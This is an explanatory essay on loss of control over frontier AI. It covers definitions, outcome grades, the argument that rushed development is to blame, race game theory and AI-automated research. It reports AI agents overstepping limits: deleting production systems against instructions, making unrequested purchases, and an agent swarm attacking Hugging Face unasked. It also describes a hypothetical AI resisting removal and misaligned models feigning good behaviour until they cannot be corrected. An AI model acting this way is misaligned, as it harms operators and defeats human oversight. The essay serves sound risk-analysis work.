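# How rushed AI development could lead to loss of control, and the safeguards proposed

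## What loss of control means and why speed is blamed for it

"Loss of control" means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The systems in question are mostly frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, built by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. People increasingly run these models as agents, which take many steps on their own, such as running code, using websites and sending messages, instead of only answering questions. Many researchers at these companies, and some of their chief executives, now argue that the danger comes chiefly from speed, because developers may be improving models and giving them real work faster than anyone can understand, test and correct them.

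### Control and its loss

Much of the literature on loss of control never explains what control is. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control in terms of the "setting and getting of goals". A person or group is in control if it can set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, and an honest lottery player does not control the draw, because they cannot reliably win.

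On this account, control requires the ability to set and change goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to handle obstacles; and parts whose aims agree well enough with those of the whole. For example, engineers at a company that runs a coding agent need to see what the agent is doing and step in before it does damage. If the agent takes a thousand actions in the time a reviewer takes to read about the first, the reviewer still has the authority to stop it but no longer has a working loop, even if the agent's aims are good.

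Control in this sense comes in degrees, and Chin and colleagues insist on asking who has it and at what level. They also note that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, as when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms a court. This view usefully covers more than machine takeover, but it is very broad, since by their own account such losses have been possible for a long time.

Official definitions are narrower, and they conflict. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares two of them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition in the International AI Safety Report requires "no clear path to regaining control". An agent that ignores an instruction but stops when someone cuts its power could count as a loss of control under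 the European wording but would not under the report's.

Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research responded by grading the outcomes. They searched 130 publications for scenarios and found 40 that described a loss of control, of which only 12 were concrete enough to put a price on. From these they drew three grades. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders could detect uncontrolled AI from public information, has since adopted them.

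Deviation, the mildest grade, is harm or inconvenience that people can easily contain. In one case, a coding agent wiped a production database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. In another, OpenAI's web agent Operator bought a product when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. Bounded loss of control means great damage that people can contain, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In a fictional example, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow drastically, and the system resists removal while people take machines offline. Strict loss of control is total and permanent, and the standard example is human extinction. Of the 12 scenarios with cost estimates, eight are bounded and four are strict.

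Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control proper, though they allow that some deviations may be early warnings. They cap deviation at an economic loss of about $1.4 billion, a figure adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events. The grades rest on rough measurements. The scale is meant to have two axes, severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), but they used the same cost estimate for both. The middle grade covers everything from a very expensive cyberattack to a war.

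People can also lose control of AI gradually. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists and found that as agents prove useful, their operators check the output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done and unintentionally hand over decisions to them.

### Why builders cannot read a model's behaviour off its code

A frontier model is a very large arithmetic procedure with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are random at the start of training. The model repeatedly predicts how a stretch of text continues, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to make the right continuation a little more likely. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model can write, translate and program. In a later phase, it attempts tasks such as answering a question or repairing a piece of software, and a person, another model or an automatic check scores each attempt.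 The procedure then strengthens whatever produced high scores, including any shortcuts or cheats. This is one way a model can become misaligned, which means that it pursues aims or uses methods its developers did not intend.

Developers then run evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do and how it behaves. They often use the model inside the company before selling access to the public.

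Engineers write the code that does a model's arithmetic and adjusts its weights, but much the same code could produce a well-behaved model or a badly behaved one. The difference lies in the weights, which nobody wrote and which carry no labels. When an ordinary program misbehaves, a programmer can usually find the faulty line, whereas a misbehaving model has no such line. Researchers have partial methods for looking inside a model, but builders still learn what it does largely by running it and watching.

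Monitoring an AI system takes time, and a test covers only the situations its designers anticipated. Bollinger and colleagues consider the gap between laboratory testing and real use the central problem in detecting loss of control. In their example, from December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business received a routine bug to fix. The agent decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the live system, and the service went down for 13 hours.

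### The speed argument

Different people put the argument in different ways. Laid out in steps, it runs as follows.

1. The capability of frontier models grows at a certain rate, and at present that rate is high.
2. Understanding of the models, and safeguards against their faults, grow more slowly.
3. Developers put models to use before the gap closes.
4. Some faults, once a model is in use, cannot be undone.

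So if developers continue at this pace, they are likely at some point to deploy a model with a serious fault that nobody has found or can reverse. A slower pace would make that less likely.

Few people who follow the field now dispute that AI capabilities are advancing quickly. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He makes the comparison to show how far lawmaking lags (Amodei, 2026).

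The argument depends mostly on the premise about safeguards, which is also the hardest to check because capability and understanding have no common unit of measurement. How the gap between them would widen is easier to explain. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes at length the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who argues that slow human work used to leave a buffer of time between one model and the next. Researchers used that time to probe the new model and design better tests, and everyone else used it to secure their systems. Automating the work of building models removes this buffer, which nobody had planned as a safeguard.

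AI can also speed up safety research, and if it speeds up both safety and capability work equally, the gap between them need not grow. The claim that faster progress widens the gap therefore assumes that capability work is easier to automate than the work of understanding and correcting models. Fast progress alone does not establish this assumption, but it may well be true, since computing a score on a programming task is easier than judging a model's aims.

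The premise about early use depends on competition between developers, while the premise about irreversible faults requires only a few such faults. Most failures so far have been reversible. For example, an operator can restore a database from a backup. If every fault were reversible, there would be a good case for quick release, since users find problems that no laboratory would. But a developer who has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies, and nobody can reliably predict which faults will be permanent.

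Other arguments start from one dangerous ability. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, has warned that frontier agents can now find and exploit real software vulnerabilities, which could enable cyberattacks at scale without safeguards. Developers can respond directly by testing for that ability and restricting access to any model that has it. The speed argument doesn't depend on a particular ability or a malicious user. This is an advantage as long as Stix and colleagues are right that researchers have not agreed on which abilities would let a model cause a loss of control, or at what level, because developers cannot screen for an ability that nobody has identified. But the speed argument is vague, because there is so far no equivalent of a hacking test's pass mark for deciding when development is too fast.

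### From the pause letter to Amodei's essay

The argument first reached a wide audience in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Its signatories described an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control. The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May, but the leading developers did not pause.

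On 28 July 2026, people at AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and warned of a real danger that AI capabilities would then outpace people's "ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They added that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The statement asks the US government to back an international programme to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development at the frontier.

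Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories want the means to slow AI development if it ever becomes necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Daniel Eth, who writes on AI safety, compared a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car unless someone can turn the engine off.

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, in *Pacing the Frontier*, a plain-text copy of the signatory list from the day of publication. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The official page soon showed 1,171, and a few days later the programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324. The names include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The list is remarkable for an industry of rivals, but it is lopsided, since nearly half of the first day's signatures came from Anthropic.

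Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do.

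Amodei says that attack did minimal economic damage, so it was a deviation on the Apollo scale. He fears that within six to 12 months, a swarm with the same misalignment and more ability could turn much of the internet's infrastructure into a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would put it far inside the bounded grade. This is one well-placed person's forecast, but it exposes a weakness in grading incidents by economic damage, which doesn't measure how close an incident came to something worse.

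Amodei also thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone effectively, so studying their alignment was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models show the faults that alignment research needs to study. He believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk.

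In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but asks why Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, should have a say in how fast AI is developed when his company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. That is a good reason to keep the decision out of Amodei's hands, but a weaker objection to the argument for limiting speed, which outsiders had been making since 2023, when Anthropic was not in front.

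### Misalignment at any speed

The main rival view is that pace is secondary. If nobody knows how to give a very capable system the right aims, building it slowly only delays the loss of control. Much of the older literature leaned this way. Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, as Chin and colleagues summarise it, treats matching a machine's objectives to human values as the central challenge.

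Amodei and Mowshowitz disagreed in late 2026 about whether careful development can keep the risk of losing control small. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, calls this a theory of "operational excellence" and complains that Amodei asserts it instead of arguing for it. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that the same will be true of systems that outperform people at nearly everything.

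The complaint is fair. Earlier, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei answered the most pessimistic version of the rival view by arguing that belief in inevitable doom is false and self-fulfilling, but this does not address the milder claim that care may not be enough. The rival view also has a gap. Stix and colleagues argue that even if researchers solved alignment, ordinary malfunctions could still cause a loss of control, and testing for malfunctions is the sort of work that haste cuts short.

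Many people hold some of both. Drake Thomas of Anthropic gladly signed the July statement and puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at something like 40%. Dean Ball of OpenAI also signed it, and he expects that things will probably go extraordinarily well with even moderate prudence.

They disagree about how much extra time would improve safety, and developers could partly measure that. A developer could hold a model's capability fixed, spend several more months working on its faults, and record how often it still misbehaves in situations it does not recognise as tests. If the rate barely changed, extra time would do little for safety. If it fell sharply, the developer could apply the same methods to a more capable successor. The speed argument would be much stronger if the improvement kept carrying over from one generation to the next. If the old faults instead came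 back with each jump in ability, or survived in forms that are harder to detect, the results would strongly support the rival view.

Incident records can also help show whether haste is to blame. Haste is the more likely cause if investigators mostly trace failures to skipped steps, such as unread logs, and the less likely one if failures keep occurring in models whose developers took every known precaution. The Hugging Face case suggests haste, or at least poor supervision. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's models had shared a message board for months of training before anyone at the company noticed.

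For all of this evidence, bad results would be much more informative than good ones. A sufficiently capable misaligned model might behave well for as long as its developers could correct it, so both views predict good results until then. Amodei offers his estimate of a year or two as a belief, without a measurement to support it.

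## Why competing developers cut back on safety work

The speed argument holds only if developers put models to use before anyone has found and fixed their faults. The usual explanation for why they would do so is competition. A company that spends three extra months testing a model bears all the losses from the delay, including lost customers and a smaller lead, while most of the people who would suffer in a disaster are outside the company. Its rivals face the same choice, so each has a reason to be slightly less careful than the others.

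Developers have to hold back when their AI is about to become more capable than they can safely handle. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that competition makes this harder. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people.) *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racers are likely to become secretive, which makes it harder for the public to debate the dangers.

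These arguments show that competition pushes developers to cut back on safety work, but not how strong that pressure is or what would reduce it. Several researchers have used game theory to work out both.

### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level. If it doesn't work, it causes a disaster. For example, a team that wins with a safety level of 0.8 has a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

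Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. The team values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards rivals. A team with enmity 0 does not mind who wins, while one with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The follower has two options:

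- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the follower values that success at 1 − *e*, so it expects *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can undercut the leader. To win, it has to make up its deficit by being less safe than the leader by more than Δ. The safest way to do that is to choose a level just under *s* − Δ, which is also roughly the payoff it expects.

The follower gains by undercutting the leader when *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader wants to succeed, so it chooses the highest safety level that doesn't tempt the follower to undercut it, which is Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula, arguing that at this point the follower's gain from winning no longer makes up for the extra risk.

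With enmity 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. With enmity 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The follower's expected payoff is then 0.3 whether it lets the leader win (0.6 × 0.5) or cuts its own safety enough to overtake (0.6 − 0.3), so it has no reason to cut further.

Under the same formula, a leader that is more careful than its lead allows can make disaster more likely. If the leader in the first example chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower would win with a level just under 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be about 80%.

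The model's results depend heavily on enmity, and a value of 1 is extreme for a company. Coming second in a market is disappointing, but few executives would consider it as bad as a catastrophe that ruins them too. If enmity is 0.3 or lower, a lead of 0.3 is enough for complete safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds profit sharing to the model, which should help by lowering enmity, since a company that receives part of a rival's winnings has less reason to mind losing.

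### Why knowing more can make the race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also compared what happens when teams know different amounts about each other. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners. With μ set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
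|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

If the two ignorant teams have enmity 1 and are both at full safety, neither cuts its safety. A team that gives up 0.1 of its safety raises its chance of winning by only five percentage points, because the other team is probably not close enough for 0.1 to matter. This gain is cancelled out by the added 10% risk of disaster in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway.

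When both teams know their own and each other's capabilities, they can tell when the race is close, and the leader then has to drop most of its precautions to stay ahead. A team that knows it has a large lead can be more careful, but safety cannot go above its maximum of 1, so the added safety in those races does not make up for the safety lost in close ones.

In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, disaster is never more likely when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, than when they know something. But it can be less likely when teams know every team's capability than when each knows only its own. With two teams, enmity 0.5 and μ at 1, the chance of disaster is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when both teams know both capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this reversal in the body of the paper, but their abstract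 overstates the result by saying that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own.

More teams usually make things worse. If five teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, each wins only a fifth of the time, so a team loses less by being reckless, while cutting corners still improves its odds by as much as before. When all capabilities are public, a larger field tends to put the runner-up closer to the leader. At μ = 2, the average gap shrinks from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins in a large field.

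The model is useful for showing which changes would help, but these percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody has measured enmity or μ for a real company. It implies that companies should merge or find ways to make losing less painful, and that making a close race more visible could increase the risk.

### How people play a race game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han reported how real people behave in a related game. They recruited 471 people online, and their main analysis covers 338 of them in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company racing one competitor.

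In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Choosing Safe moved a player's company forward one step, and choosing Unsafe moved it one and a half. Each round also paid each player 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 units and the Safe player got 0.6. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending each time. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

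Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, reaching 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who chose it in every round.

These rules can keep both players choosing Unsafe even though both would do better if they switched to Safe together. With the maximum at 60%, two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 units each, while two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 27. But a player who always chooses Safe against a rival who never does can expect only about 5, so when both are choosing Unsafe, neither gains by switching alone.

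In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, participants chose Unsafe in 58% of decisions from the second round on. The rate was 64% when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was 60% or 90%. The results supported neither of the two predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made practically no difference (a standardised effect of −0.03, where 0.2 counts as small), and participants' general taste for gambling, measured beforehand, did not predict Unsafe choices. The 10% group differed from the other two by a standardised effect of about 0.3, but the researchers added that group after seeing how the first participants behaved.

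In exploratory analysis, the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were roughly twice as high after a rival had done so. In a different regression, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds rose by only about a third, and that increase could plausibly be chance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect which players were paired.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the word "drives" in the paper's title suggests. Participants who were behind chose Unsafe more readily than those who were ahead. In the most detailed analysis, when both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. But this result was only just statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out what participants had done in the first round. Among participants who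 had just chosen Unsafe themselves, those further behind were, if anything, less likely to choose it again.

A game like this can show that ordinary people often respond to recklessness with recklessness, even when they bear the risk themselves. Because every participant had a rival, though, the results cannot establish that competition causes recklessness. They are also weak evidence of how often a company would cut corners, since companies have boards, regulators and reputations, and far more than £2 at stake. The game may even understate the problem in one respect, because a player's setbacks hurt only that player, whereas an AI company's mistakes can hurt people who had no part in the race.

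AI models are poor substitutes for human players in this game. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven models play the same game and versions of it with up to five companies. Even models that could recite the rules well sometimes failed to keep track of the race or work out expected payoffs. Adding competitors had no consistent effect across models, so these simulations cannot yet test the prediction that more competitors make a race more dangerous.

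### What specialists expect

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds from September to November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers.

Competitive dynamics tied with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks as the most severe risks, at 3.49 on a scale of 1 to 5. The experts on average saw a 16.6% chance that competition would lead to a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The figure fell to about 7% if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions, one of the largest drops for any risk in the study. The experts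 apparently think that policy can reduce the danger from competitive pressure.

Consistent with the models, experts named race pressure and the advantage of being first as causes of the most severe risks. They assigned the most responsibility for preventing harm to governments and developers of general-purpose AI. Saeri and colleagues worry that both groups' efforts could weaken together, because competitive pressure tempts developers to lobby for weaker rules.

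This is still only expert opinion, and it may be too pessimistic. Experts volunteered for the study and rated only the risks they knew about, and Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. The study defined competitive dynamics as racing that increases the risk of unsafe releases, so experts rated how bad this effect is but were not asked whether it exists. When all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, competition was not among the five picked most often.

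### Can safety win customers and staff?

The 2013 model and the experiment both assume that safety work always slows development. The experiment took its structure from *To regulate or not* (2019), a model in which careful developers pay an extra cost and also move more slowly. In practice, some safety work makes a product better. For example, a coding agent that deletes databases is hard to sell, so a company that fixes the fault gains customers.

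*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market in which companies build their own products on a provider's AI model. Accidents cost these companies money, so they are willing to pay the provider for extra safety training. In the paper's model, the provider bears no liability or loss of reputation, so it does the training because customers will pay for it.

Amodei makes a broader claim, which he calls the "Race to the Top". By this he means showing that responsible practices are possible and letting market-like forces spread them, not building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. His best example is recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He reports that customers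 and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

There is some support for this beyond his own account. A pseudonymous critic who thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed still grants, in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Axios noted in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the company stood up to the Pentagon. Neither is strong evidence, and a few days of downloads may have little to do with safety. The same article reported that AI companies are loosening their safeguards under competition, and quoted Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute saying that all the labs "succumb to the incentives".

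Customers and recruits can reward a company only for safety work they can see. *Don't rely on a race to the top* accepts that competition fixes some faults, because customers complain when a model is unreliable. But a customer can't easily tell whether a company spent two weeks or two months looking for hidden aims in a model that has behaved well so far. Customers also have little reason to pay for protection against harm that would fall mostly on strangers. Market pressure is therefore likely to be weakest on the faults that matter most for loss of control.

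Mowshowitz objects that by competing at the frontier, Anthropic pushes rivals towards more powerful AI as well as better practices, and he thinks even the best current practices are badly inadequate. He also suspects that some job candidates praise Anthropic's practices because they want to fit in there, which could mislead other companies about what recruits care about.

Amodei acknowledges that the race to the top works better for the leading company, though it still works to some extent from behind, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. He now wants laws that limit the pace of development, so he evidently does not think example and market pressure are enough.

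In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before leaving that year, traces the problem inside the company to a sincere belief that the world is better off with Anthropic in front. If that is true, any safety measure that risks the lead has an ethical downside as well as a commercial one, and compromises on safety become easier to justify. Zarkesh recalls that the company was at first unsure whether to do capability research at all, later aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see pushing forward as desirable. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) makes a harsher complaint, in support of a public statement that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first".

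Zarkesh's account is one former employee's view, but it describes a motive that the 2013 model leaves out. The model treats enmity as simply a dislike of losing. A developer that believes its rivals are careless has a principled reason to want them to lose, and that reason may grow stronger the more seriously the developer takes safety. Many people in the United States reason the same way about China.

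### More firms, more time and more than one decision

Later models drop some of the other assumptions. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As in the 2013 model, more firms meant more danger, because each put a larger share into speed. They also found that once the market grows beyond a certain size, firms keep racing even though they can expect to lose more than they gain from reaching AGI. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that this happens because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result for a race between two players, where the shared catastrophe doesn't affect either player's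 decision and both rush.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about restraint by a single firm. In their model, if one firm can convincingly commit to caution, its rivals should slow down too, whereas in the 2013 model, a leader that is too careful loses to a less careful rival. The difference matters to a company deciding whether to be the first to commit to caution, and it depends on whether rivals see the company's caution as a chance to overtake it or as a reason to slow down.

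In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) modelled three labs in the period between AI that automates programming and AI that outperforms human experts in every field. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance at a commercial prize, though the winner does not automatically take everything. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain. In the model, racing labs get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to serve the labs' joint interest, they take 69 months and the chance is 4.1%. If only one lab follows the rule, the others slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

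Gan also modeled requiring every lab to put a quarter of its computing power into safety, up from 5%. The chance of catastrophe fell only to 53.6%. In his model, this helps much less than slowing down because safety knowledge takes time to build up.

The 18 months and the 75% come from a published scenario, not from measurements. Gan then set the strength of competition in the model so that the labs would choose to race at that speed. The model can show how much competition would explain such a race, but it is not evidence that companies are in one.

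Letting firms decide more than once makes the largest difference. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously choose their speed while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm's AI is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm earns money throughout and can pause, watch its rival and start again.

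Fudenberg and Koh find that the outcome depends on how dangerous the technology is. Both firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high, the leading firm stops once it is a certain distance ahead of safety knowledge and waits for safety or its rival to catch up. At intermediate risk, either pattern can sustain itself, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. This waiting is easier to sustain when safety research progresses faster and firms are more patient. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* challenges the common view of the race as a game in which rushing is best whatever the other side does, and lets readers enter their own estimate of the chance of doom. That estimate matters because the level of risk helps determine whether firms race.

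The result is encouraging, but the firms in this model know how large the risk is. Real developers disagree widely about it, and one that believes the risk is small will race even if it is large. Safety research in the model also advances at the same rate whatever the firms do, so they can outpace it but not neglect it.

Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion about information. When firms can temporarily hide new capabilities, pacing becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that abandons it can build a larger lead before its rival notices. In the 2013 model, each team decides only once, so a team may learn that the race is close but cannot respond to a rival's next move. In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead and all of them would slow to the coordinated pace. He notes, however, that real publication is slower and less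 complete, and that it also reaches foreign rivals.

Fudenberg and Koh's version seems closer to the truth for companies that decide repeatedly, and it implies that secrecy about unreleased models is a safety problem. A company can now use its most capable model internally for some time before competitors learn what the model can do.

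## How AI that helps build AI leaves less time for safety

Developers use capable unreleased models for several purposes, and one of the main ones is building the next model. If this makes new models arrive sooner, safety researchers have less time to study each model before a better one replaces it, even at a company that skips no tests.

### The feedback loop

AI research involves several kinds of work. Researchers decide what to try, design an experiment, write the code, run it on expensive chips and work out what the results mean. Until recently, people did nearly all of this. The feedback loop starts when a model takes over part of it:

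1. A new model writes code and runs experiments faster or more cheaply than people can.
2. Researchers test more ideas each month, so they find more improvements.
3. The next model arrives sooner, or is better than it would otherwise have been.
4. That model does more of the work, perhaps including the choice of what to research, and the cycle repeats.

In full recursive self-improvement, AI systems would design and train their successors without people, but today's version is partial. OpenAI writes in *Research acceleration* (2026) that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. Anthropic considers three possible futures, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*: the trend may stall, AI may do much of the development while people choose the direction, or AI may design its own successors.

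A loop like this can speed up, run steadily or die out. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses an equation from the economics of research to tell these cases apart. Its work concerns a "software intelligence explosion", which means runaway progress from better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips. In its simplest form, with ^ meaning "to the power of", the equation is:

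*g* = *k* × *R*^λ ÷ *A*^β

- *A* is the quality of AI software, or how much useful work an AI does with a given amount of computing power.
- *g* is the rate at which *A* grows, for example in per cent per month.
- *R* is research effort, from people and AI together.
- λ (lambda) is how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because twenty researchers duplicate some of each other's work and don't make discoveries twice as fast as ten.
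- β (beta) is how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.
- *k* is a constant that sets the units.

While people do all the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Under full automation, *R* depends on *A*, because better software lets the same chips run more and better AI researchers. If *R* is proportional to *A*, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ − β). When λ is larger than β, every improvement raises the growth rate. When they are equal, growth is steady. When β is larger, growth slows because improvements get harder to find faster than AI adds research effort.

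Forethought combines the two into a single number, *r* = λ/β, which is roughly how many times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The range includes values on both sides of the break-even point of 1, so software progress could either accelerate into an intelligence explosion or fizzle out.

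Even when *r* is above 1, the acceleration can be gradual. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, *r* is 1.2, but each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by only 7%. Software quality would have to double ten times before progress was twice as fast.

### How much of the research AI does already

Researchers can't measure *r* directly, so most measurements are of what models can do and how much researchers use them. The best known is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed experts on a set of tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve relating each model's success rate to the time a person needs. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve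 crosses 50%.

In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. However, METR is finding the newest models harder to measure.

Computers can check the answers to these tasks, and developers can train models directly on such work. METR also tried tasks that need judgement. It asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The research group Epoch AI likewise found faster progress mainly in programming and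 mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check.

Companies have started to publish figures on how they use AI in their own research. At the start of 2026, the typical OpenAI researcher made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, however much the agent gets done. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. Humans had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

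OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November, estimates that in October, agents working without help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The figure relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so outsiders should be cautious about it. Even if Claude did that 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speed-up has to come partly from AI helping with the work that people still lead.

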